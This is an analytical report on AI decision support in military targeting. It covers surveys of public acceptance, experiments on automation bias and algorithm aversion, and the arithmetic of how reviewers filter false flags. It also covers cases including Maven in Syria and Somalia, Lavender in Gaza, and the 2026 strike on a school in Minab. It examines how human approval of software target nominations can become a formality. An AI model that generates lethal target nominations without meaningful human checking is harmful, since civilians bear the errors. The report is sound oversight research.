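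This is a strong case for paying more attention to decision support, but a weaker one for relaxing the rules on autonomous weapons, which could also lead to more attacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* refers to studies suggesting that countries are more willing to start conflicts when they can send autonomous systems instead of troops. Wood and colleagues say autonomous weapons may raise fewer worries about people offloading their decisions, but pose other serious risks because they can act without human input and sometimes without oversight.

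### What people in nine countries accept

Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three uses were non-lethal and three were lethal, and each group covered three levels of automation.

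| Use of AI | Type | Average of the nine countries | Lowest and highest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Non-lethal, decision support | 5.27 | Finland 5.04, China 5.50 |
| Recommend safe evacuation routes | Non-lethal, human in the loop | 5.15 | UK 4.94, China 5.47 |
| Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Non-lethal, autonomous | 5.10 | UK 4.71, China 5.52 |
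| Identify possible targets for air strikes | Lethal, decision support | 5.05 | UK 4.67, China 5.41 |
| Suggest attack options during combat | Lethal, human in the loop | 4.92 | UK 4.45, China 5.40 |
| Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention | Lethal, autonomous | 4.51 | UK 3.89, Taiwan 5.06 |

People accepted AI that identifies targets for air strikes almost as readily as AI that analyses satellite images. Support fell further for fully autonomous force, in which the AI also carries out the attack. In every country, this drop was larger than the one between analysing satellite images and identifying targets. The largest drop in public support therefore comes roughly where existing rules draw the line. But average support for fully autonomous force fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom.

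These ratings seem to conflict with answers to another question. Respondents strongly agreed that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control, with averages from 5.49 in China to 6.17 in Germany. Yet in eight of the nine countries, they rated a system that makes such decisions without human control as more appropriate than not. The question described it as a defence system, which may have sounded more acceptable than a drone that hunts for targets. Some people may also hold the principle less firmly when they picture an enemy attack.

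Moral opposition to lethal autonomy was only weakly related to attitudes to military AI in general. After the researchers controlled for other attitudes and for age, sex and education, people one standard deviation more opposed rated the six uses only 0.02 points lower on average and the autonomous lethal system 0.17 points lower. Believing that AI benefits society mattered far more, raising the two ratings by 0.63 and 0.74 points.

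The averages probably overstate support somewhat, because people with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six uses unrated. In France, 28.5% of respondents said they could not assess any of the six, compared with 6.6% in China. The survey also covered only internet users and left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of these systems.

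A survey like this can show which restrictions the public would probably support and that unease about autonomous killing extends well beyond campaigners, but not whether such killing is wrong or whether human control works. The question about air strikes left out how carefully anyone would check the targets, so some respondents may have pictured a commander reviewing detailed evidence and others a quick approval.

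### Which arguments depend on careful checking

If people at a headquarters approve every nomination without looking, a wrong label leads to an attack on the farmer almost as surely as it would with an autonomous drone. Nobody judges the particular target, and the officer who signed the order is responsible only on paper. The arguments from indirect harm, human judgment and responsibility all fail in this case, because each depends on people checking well. The argument from protecting civilians mostly fails too, since better information protects them only if someone uses it to call off or change a strike. The argument from the variety of uses still holds, because repair software isn't a weapon, but it is a practical point about how to write rules.

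Only the objection to machines deciding to kill rests on moral principle. It would apply to the sorting software in this headquarters as much as to the autonomous drone, because the person who pressed the button did not make the moral decision that the principle demands.

If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than people who check carefully, the argument from indirect harm would favour the weapons, but the moral principle would still forbid them. Two people could therefore agree on every error rate and still disagree about autonomous weapons. Their disagreements about image sorting would be easier to settle with evidence, because most of them concern how people respond to the labels they see on screen.

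## How well do people check what the machine recommends?

In experiments, people reject many of a machine's mistakes, but rarely all of them. US Army cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, and trained sonar operators accepted about one false alert in four. Most radiologists did far worse when given a wrong answer that they thought came from an AI. People also reject some correct advice. All these experiments used simulated decisions, and some resemble targeting much more than others.

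### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias can lead an analyst to approve the farmer's truck as a target because the software labelled it "military truck" (an error of commission), or to overlook a real military truck because the software didn't flag it (an error of omission).

Researchers call the opposite tendency algorithm aversion: rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgment. An analyst with this tendency might discard the machine's correct flags on military vehicles, or ignore its correct warning that a supposed troop carrier is a civilian bus.

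### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, has also studied automation bias. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

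People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was about 20% among people who knew least about AI, 25% among those with moderate knowledge and 16% among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to people who know a little about AI overestimating how well they understand it. People who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers on an AI's advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. These figures include sensible changes of mind, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error.

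For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the AI was wrong and the picture was clear enough to check, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for civilians. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in testing, but this hardly affected civilians.

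The same study reports algorithm aversion in about 45% of trials in both groups, but this is weak evidence of distrust and doesn't show that distrust is much more common than automation bias. The figure counts everyone who kept their first answer after receiving correct advice. Judging by the number of trials, this includes people who were right from the start.

It is also unclear whether military training explains the cadets' better results. They took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar, and they did better in practice, getting 77% right against the civilians' 52%. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. The task imitates one part of air defence fairly well, since a crew may have seconds to classify an aircraft from a few features, but it leaves out colleagues,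 other sensors and real consequences.

### Soldiers, sonar operators and radiologists

The experiments that most resemble targeting found more distrust than automation bias. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that reconstructed the interface and functions of a real military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever the software recommends. But they may not have been wrong to refuse, because someone can trust the software's identification of a target and still think the attack would kill too many civilians.

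The study closest to an image analyst's work comes from the US Navy. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty service members who had trained to find threats on the sea floor. Participants scrolled through sonar images on which software had circled possible targets, and clicked "Accept" or "Reject" for each circle. When rested, they accepted about 27% of the false cues and rejected about 22% of the correct ones. They found 79% of the main targets, about the same as without the software. They had up to three hours and used less than two on average, so a lack of time doesn't explain their mistakes. Checking a machine's marks on unclear images is very similar to what Maven's analysts do, although the participants weren't deciding whether to attack.

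Radiologists are also experts at reading images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed new AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. Choosing between categories of mammogram may be a finer judgment than telling a tank from a car, so these figures could exaggerate the problem for easy targets, but they are more relevant to blurred or ambiguous ones.

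*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results, but its task was the least realistic. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They had to remember which symbol had accompanied one of the pictures, and then decide whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their identification 58% of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 participants, and 67% of the time in an online one with 423. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% when the robot disagreed.

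Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants relied on a hazy memory and never learned whether the robot was right, so it was reasonable for them to consider a second opinion. An analyst usually doesn't have to rely on memory, because the image is still on the screen.

### What makes people trust or distrust a machine

A machine's past accuracy affects how carefully people check it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Frequent false alarms reduce this bias, and mistakes that look obvious to people especially damage trust. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people relied less on software that had failed on easy targets, even though it was perfect on difficult ones.

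The same detector could therefore encourage different habits in different places. In the earlier invented example, only 15% of its flags are right when it searches for a few insurgents, so analysts might start dismissing correct flags too. Near the front line, 96% are right, so an analyst could accept every flag and seldom be wrong, but would approve 80 civilian vehicles along with the 1,800 military ones.

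Time pressure also increases reliance on machines, though the measured effect is small. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people compared faces and then saw a facial recognition system's decision. They changed their answer in 14.8% of trials under low time pressure and 17.7% under high pressure. This reliance made them more accurate because the system was good. Following a good system in a hurry can be sensible, but it makes people less likely to notice the system's occasional mistakes. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* gives the example of a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones in combat and, in the rush, overlooks one civilian aircraft on a list of targets.

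The sonar operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and repeated the task during the night and the next morning. They found as many targets as before and accepted no more false cues, but as they tired, their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Their average confidence in their false alarms rose from 2.1 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. This could matter in a headquarters where commanders use an analyst's confidence to decide whether to ask for another look.

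Warnings about reliability don't always work. Cadets paid attention to whether the adviser had been extensively tested, but most participants in Holbrook's study deferred to the robot even though it had told them it could make mistakes. Both descriptions concerned the system as a whole, and a confidence score of 0.8 beside a particular truck might influence an analyst differently.

High stakes can make people more careful. Holbrook's participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, and the Israeli personnel were most sceptical when an attack threatened many civilians. An organisation can undermine this caution by making it harder to disagree. If approving a nomination takes one click but rejecting it requires a written explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to approve.

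### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado and killed both crew members. In April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

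Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its "identification friend or foe" system, which is supposed to recognise friendly aircraft by radio. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The established practice of favouring the automated settings made that error more likely to lead to an attack.

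A Patriot crew sees aircraft only as symbols on a screen, and may die if it wrongly ignores a missile warning. Carelessness alone therefore does not explain why the crews believed the software. They needed a working, independent source that could show them the classification was wrong.

Wrongly distrusting the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

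### How much difference a reviewer makes

The detector in the invented example flagged 18 military vehicles and about 100 civilian ones. The number of civilian vehicles that stay on the list depends heavily on the reviewer.

| Reviewer | Correct flags approved | False flags approved | Share of approvals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95% of false flags | 18 | 5 | 78% |
| Performs like the rested sonar operators | 14 | 27 | 34% |
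| Catches half of false flags | 18 | 50 | 26% |
| No reviewer | 18 | 100 | 15% |

The second row uses the rates from the sonar experiment, including how often the operators rejected correct cues. The other rows assume that reviewers keep every correct flag. An analyst looking at trucks might do better or worse than a sonar operator, but the second row shows that a trained and reasonably careful person can remove most of the mistakes and still leave a list that is mostly wrong.

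Checking gets harder as the number of nominations grows. Two reviewers on duty around the clock have 2,880 minutes a day between them, or almost 3 minutes for each of 1,000 nominations but only about 35 seconds for each of 5,000. If both have to look at every nomination, those times halve. The professional analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) took an average of 27 seconds just to judge whether an image was real or AI-generated. Someone reviewing a target also has to consider who is nearby and what the attack would achieve.

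When the number of nominations rises and reviewers check each one less well, the two effects multiply. Suppose the mix of correct and false flags stays the same, and reviewers with 3 minutes catch 95% of the false ones. They would approve about 42 false nominations out of 1,000. If reviewers with 35 seconds caught only half, they would approve about 2,120 out of 5,000, which is fifty times as many wrong approvals from five times as many nominations. The face-matching experiment gives no reason to expect time pressure alone to cause such a steep decline, but reviewers who still caught 95% would approve about 210 false nominations out of 5,000.

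### When approval is only a formality

Some critics argue that a system whose users approve nearly everything is in effect an autonomous weapon. If a reviewer would approve any name or vehicle on the list, removing the reviewer would not change whom the force attacks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) adds that a person can be present without being in control, for instance if they have to work too fast, cannot see the underlying data or belong to an organisation that rewards speed over verification. Reports of very short reviews in Gaza have made this argument prominent. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

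*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out two conditions: the system's behaviour must respond to a person's reasons, and it must be traceable to somebody who understood the system and could influence it. A reviewer who approves everything satisfies neither condition. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing simulated drones, adds that a person may not deserve to be held morally responsible if the software has left them too little to decide.

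The critics are right about what happens to a truck wrongly recommended as a target. But image sorting still differs from an autonomous drone because the attack waits if the reviewer leaves the desk, while the drone carries on without one.

Reviewers may be checking properly even when reviews are short and approval rates are high. A reviewer may recognise a tank in ten seconds, and may approve nearly everything because nearly everything is correct. Commanders could test this by secretly adding nominations they know are false to the queue, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. The check would be a formality if reviewers approved all of them, but the critics would be wrong about that unit if reviewers rejected 95%.

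Kahn and colleagues point out that a military's procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Responsibility for poor checking would then lie with the senior officers who wrote or approved those procedures, rather than with the reviewer.

### Ways to restore a real check

Nadibaidze and colleagues recommend practical guidance and training to help people assess software's output critically. The cadets' results are encouraging but do not isolate the effect of training. In the study of AI-generated images, brief training helped 32 intelligence analysts perform better, but the researchers tested them only immediately afterwards and on a different task from checking a detector. In the mammogram study, the drop in accuracy for very experienced radiologists was still about three-fifths as large as for inexperienced ones, so training alone is unlikely to be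 enough.

More staff would give reviewers more time for each nomination. To spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 daily nominations, a force would need about 35 reviewers on duty at all times, or just over 100 people working eight-hour shifts. A force without that many reviewers could limit the number of nominations or set a minimum review time. The face-matching experiment supports reducing time pressure, but the sonar operators had plenty of time and still accepted a quarter of the false cues.

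Another remedy is to make people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which forcing people to think more analytically reduced their excessive trust in AI. But participants in Holbrook's own study committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still changed their minds when it disagreed. With image sorting, analysts also need the software to tell them where to look, so a workable compromise might be to show them the vehicle without its label and ask what it is. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also suggests requiring reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of approvals. These measures would make careless approval harder, but the experiments on aircraft, sonar and mammograms did not test them.

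In the Israeli experiments, explanations of the software's output reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. But Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A simple checklist may also help. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, describe an analysis of more than 1,000 reports from checkpoints in Afghanistan. Soldiers there had injured or killed 204 civilians in false alarms and had stopped no suicide car bombs. Researchers devised a rule with three questions: whether the vehicle has more than one occupant, whether it slows or stops, and whether there are other signs of a threat. If the vehicle has more than one occupant, it counts as non-hostile and the other questions are skipped. The rule produced 60%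 fewer false alarms than soldiers without it. These soldiers were not checking an AI, but their record shows that unaided human judgment can also be poor.

A second source of information could make the largest difference. In the earlier example, checking the flags against radar or radio data left about 16 correct flags and 10 false ones. A reviewer who caught only half of the false ones would approve 5 civilian vehicles, the same number as an excellent reviewer working from the original list. However, the extra check would also cause the force to miss two more military vehicles. The second source helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first and is working at the time. The Patriot's identification system was not working in 2003.

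## What happened when image sorting was used in real strikes?

In the best-documented cases, people made or approved the decision to attack, and civilians reportedly still died. The software's contribution varied. In Syria in 2019, Maven reportedly detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and an attack then killed two men. In Somalia, civilian deaths rose after Maven came into use, but too much else also changed then to attribute the rise to the software. In Gaza, Israeli officers described approving people on a computer-generated list as targets in about 20 seconds each. In Iran in 2026, the deadliest reported mistake seems to have begun with an old intelligence record that nobody had corrected.

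### A vehicle in Barisha

In October 2019 American special forces raided a compound in Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, where they had found Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of ISIS. About 300 metres away, a man called Barakat was on his way home with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. He said they were farm labourers who had spent the day at an olive press and bought coffee on the road.

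Shabibi, who investigated Maven's early use for the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, writes that American forces had aimed most of their surveillance at the compound. Maven detected a vehicle they had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After the American broadcaster NPR looked into the case, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

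The software found a vehicle that was on the road, so a test of Maven's accuracy would count this detection as a success even if everything Barakat said is true. The commander still had to judge whether the people inside threatened the raid, which a box on a screen could not show.

It is hard to know what would have happened without Maven. The soldiers might never have noticed the vehicle, and the three men might have got home. Or the soldiers might have noticed it later, when it was closer and they had less time to think. If the vehicle had been carrying ISIS fighters, the same detection could have saved American lives.

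The evidence for Maven's part is also thin. Katrina Manson describes the detection in her 2026 history of Maven, and Barakat, who could not have known what the software was doing, describes the attack. Shabibi connects the two accounts. The drone video, the software's log and the commander's radio messages could confirm the connection, but none of them are public.

### Somalia before and after Maven

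American forces had been fighting al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group, for over a decade when Maven's algorithms reached Somalia in December 2017. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of alleged US strikes in the two years before and the two years after Maven's arrival. Where sources disagree about how many people died, Airwars gives a range, and the comparison uses the lower figures. The table shows the counts reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row and the last column are calculated from those counts.

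| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 times |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the 54 additional civilian deaths. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60, roughly 35 more than before. Deadlier strikes account for the other 19.

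Maven could have contributed to the number of strikes, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up the targeting cycle, but the number was already rising. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia in President Trump's first year in office, more than triple the year before, and Maven arrived only near the end of that year. Her figure combines two countries, so it doesn't show exactly how fast strikes in Somalia were increasing. But it suggests that Airwars' "before" period mixes a quiet year with a much busier one, which makes the jump in December 2017 look sharper than it was.

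The rules for strikes had also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, forces there had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those requirements and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. The weaker protection for civilians could by itself explain why a larger share of strikes harmed them.

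The difference between the two periods could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true risk had been the same in both periods, a difference at least this large would appear roughly one time in four.

Another problem is that some of the strikes from December 2017 onward probably didn't use Maven, because, as Kraus recounts, operators at first disconnected the software. Outsiders can't tell how many, because the list of strikes that used it is classified. According to Manson's book, the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. Those figures don't apply directly to Somalia, which was more familiar to the software than most places because Maven's developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

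The casualty counts are themselves uncertain. *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (The Intercept, 2020) reported Airwars' estimate that between 71 and 139 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007, while US Africa Command admitted to two. Airwars' minimum for just four of those years is now 104, so it must have found more deaths since or changed how it counts. Recorded harm could also have risen faster than actual harm if monitors and local reporters paid closer attention after 2017.

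There is reason to doubt the military's count of civilian deaths. Africa Command announced that a strike on 2 August 2018 had killed four "terrorists" and no civilians, and after an internal assessment it dismissed an allegation that civilians had been killed. The Intercept (2019) found that the assessment raised disturbing questions about how the command decided who was a civilian.

The headline of The Intercept's version of the new investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), suggests that AI caused the rise, but Shabibi acknowledges the other changes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample of cases. A Palantir spokesperson answered that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, although the company's platform came later than the first algorithms in Somalia. The Airwars data neither support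 nor refute that claim, because Maven could have spared some civilians while looser rules led to more deaths.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The most detailed public account of how officers checked a computer's recommendations comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other structures as targets. Another system, Lavender, rated people using data such as their phone contacts. Lavender did not sort images, but it is still relevant because a person had to approve each target, as is supposed to happen with image sorting.

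In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call, two linked Israeli-Palestinian news outlets, published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that the army's Lavender system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They said intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were right, after which the army allowed much wider use of the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure it was a man.

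If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. Checking that each person was a man would remove any women among them, but it would not catch the mistakes the officers described, which were listing a policeman, a fighter's relative or somebody with the same name as a fighter. At 20 seconds each, one person could check the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. A hundred reviewers could have spent an hour on every name and finished in about nine weeks. The army could therefore have checked much more thoroughly if it had accepted slower attacks.

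Even if Lavender had been right about every name, the attacks would still have killed families. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed attacks on junior militants that it expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians. This limit was a policy set by people, not by the software. Many of these attacks hit the militants at home, and another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when they arrived there.

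The Israeli military rejected much of this account, saying it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The military has been more open about the Gospel, which it described in 2023 as a way to produce targets quickly, with a human analyst checking the machine's recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said such technology had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, compared with about 50 a year previously.

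The dispute is partly about what to call Lavender, but how carefully people checked is more important. On that question, the officers described what they did and the military described what its rules required, so both could be accurate. Several officers gave this account, and it is specific, but they remain anonymous, and their experience may not have been typical of every unit or of the later months of the war. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who review all three systems, caution that people without privileged access can hardly identify what part such software played in a particular use of force.

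Some of what the officers described may not apply to image sorting. An analyst who doubts the label "military truck" can look at the truck in the image. A Lavender score combined many pieces of data about a person, and nobody could examine them in 20 seconds. People may check images better than these officers checked names. But the Navy's sonar operators could also see the images, and they still let many false cues through.

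### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that Central Command used Claude through Maven. CNN's Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that, according to several sources, such tools flagged potential targets for commanders.

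General Michael Kurilla, a former head of Central Command, said his staff had built a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. American forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day but averaged only about a third as many per day over the first 38 days, so something other than the system probably determined the rate of strikes after the first day.

The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, about as many as American forces struck. If both figures describe the same list, people rejected almost none of the suggestions. But someone may have confused targets suggested with targets struck, and planners probably chose many of that day's targets long before the war. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes,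 but "supported" could mean anything from proposing a target to showing it on a map.

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that the White House had counted more than 13,000 targets by early April and claimed that all were legitimate military ones. The New York Times and other news organisations reported that civilian facilities had been destroyed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who succeeded Kurilla, said in a video statement quoted by Newswav that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that AI was not making lethal decisions. Both men addressed who approved the strikes, but neither said how long the approvals took, what evidence the approvers saw or how many targets they turned down.

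In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said that the systems had largely worked as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, said that militaries mainly used such systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He thought leaders had confused hitting more targets with winning the war. Software had sped up the later phases of the targeting cycle without improving the first, in which goals are set.

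### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. AP (2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war and says it killed more than 100 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults dead, according to Egypt Independent.

Satellite images indicate that the school shared a compound with a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, until the two were separated in 2016. Vision of Humanity reports that by the time of the strike, the school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

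The American targeting records were apparently out of date. In March, two sources told Reuters (2026) that the officials who prepared the target packages, the files that describe each target, seemed to have used old intelligence. The Washington Post (2026) also reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

Later reports suggest that people had several chances to correct the error. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed changes at the site years before the strike, but others missed the analyst's note, and the computer systems that might have passed it on did not communicate with each other. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this had contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings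 before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Staff could have rechecked the school in Minab weeks before the attack, because the building was fixed, it had been separate from the base for about ten years, and the United States and Israel chose when to attack. Haste alone is therefore a poor explanation, although officials told The New York Times (2026) that information sometimes goes unverified in the opening days of a war.

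Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* rejected early speculation that AI was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor that people had fed stale data into Maven, according to Military Times. Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works on AI, reaches a similar conclusion in Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), writing that people validated the strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews. If he is right, the human check took place but failed.

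These accounts make a detector error unlikely, but they don't rule out a role for software. If the old record was in Maven, the platform may have displayed it as a valid target, matched a weapon to it and passed it along faster than a person would have. A recommendation based on a bad record can also look more reliable than the record itself. Fecteau warns that reviewers may come to check whether a model's reasoning is consistent instead of challenging it independently. The available reports do not establish whether any of this happened in Minab. Investigators examined the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image-recognition models, but this doesn't show that the models were involved, because the agency also supplies satellite imagery that people analyze manually.

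Better image sorting might even have helped, because software that compared old and new satellite pictures could have flagged the changes at the compound for review. Somebody would still have had to read the flag, and the analyst's note shows that a correct warning can have no effect. An extra approval just before launch would probably have helped little if the officer giving it saw the same old record. Sending an autonomous weapon to the same coordinates would not have corrected the record either.

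Gary Corn, a legal adviser who once worked for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that an inquiry would have to determine whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and any accompanying AI output. Lawfare argues that the Defense Department is to blame whether or not AI was involved. It compares Minab with a US strike in Afghanistan in August 2021 that killed ten misidentified civilians, seven of them children. Human Rights Watch, in *Iran* (2026), concluded from the reported findings that the military had failed to take all feasible precautions.

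The Pentagon said little publicly except that it was investigating. It began an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official said the delay since then was because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, which needed more study. As of early July, the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released the findings. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that lawmakers publicly demanded them on 13 July.

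### The hearing of 16 September

Congress returned to the wider problem in September, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body that does not write laws. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers both decision-support systems and autonomous targeting. It lists five witnesses, including Feldstein, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

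Oliverio reported that the witnesses doubted human approval partly because AI leaves people less and less time to intervene. At Minab, a person's approval did not prevent the strike, but the known failures began years earlier and had little to do with the last few seconds. The officers' account of Lavender fits the witnesses' whole argument much better than Minab does. None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon or Palantir, which hold the records that could show which kind of failure is more common.

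### Records that would show more

People could approve each of these attacks without establishing the fact that the decision should have depended on. The commander at Barisha may not have known who was in the vehicle. Israeli officers reportedly confirmed that a target was male but not that he was a fighter. The people who approved the strike on Minab apparently believed the school was still part of a base.

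But cases like these can't show how often human approval works. When a reviewer rejects a bad nomination, nobody dies and journalists rarely hear of it, so the public record consists mostly of failures. Measuring the value of the human decision would take records of the nominations people refused as well as the ones they approved. For each nomination, investigators would need to know:

- who or what first noticed the target, and the label and confidence score if it was software
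- how old the supporting intelligence was, and whether anybody had checked it again
- how long each reviewer spent on it and which images or reports they opened
- who approved or rejected it, and why
- what the strike hit and whom it harmed, according to somebody outside the unit that carried it out

Some information about civilian harm from strikes is already public. In 2023 The Intercept published the Pentagon's own investigation of a 2018 drone strike in Somalia that killed a woman and a child. The Pentagon must also report civilian harm to Congress. In its latest report, it accepted that two American strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Such documents can establish harm that the military once denied or ignored. They would be far more useful here if the Pentagon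 also disclosed whether AI had helped to find the target, which it rarely does. The incident repository proposed in the Senate's defence bill could collect that information for failures and near misses, but not for strikes that went as planned.

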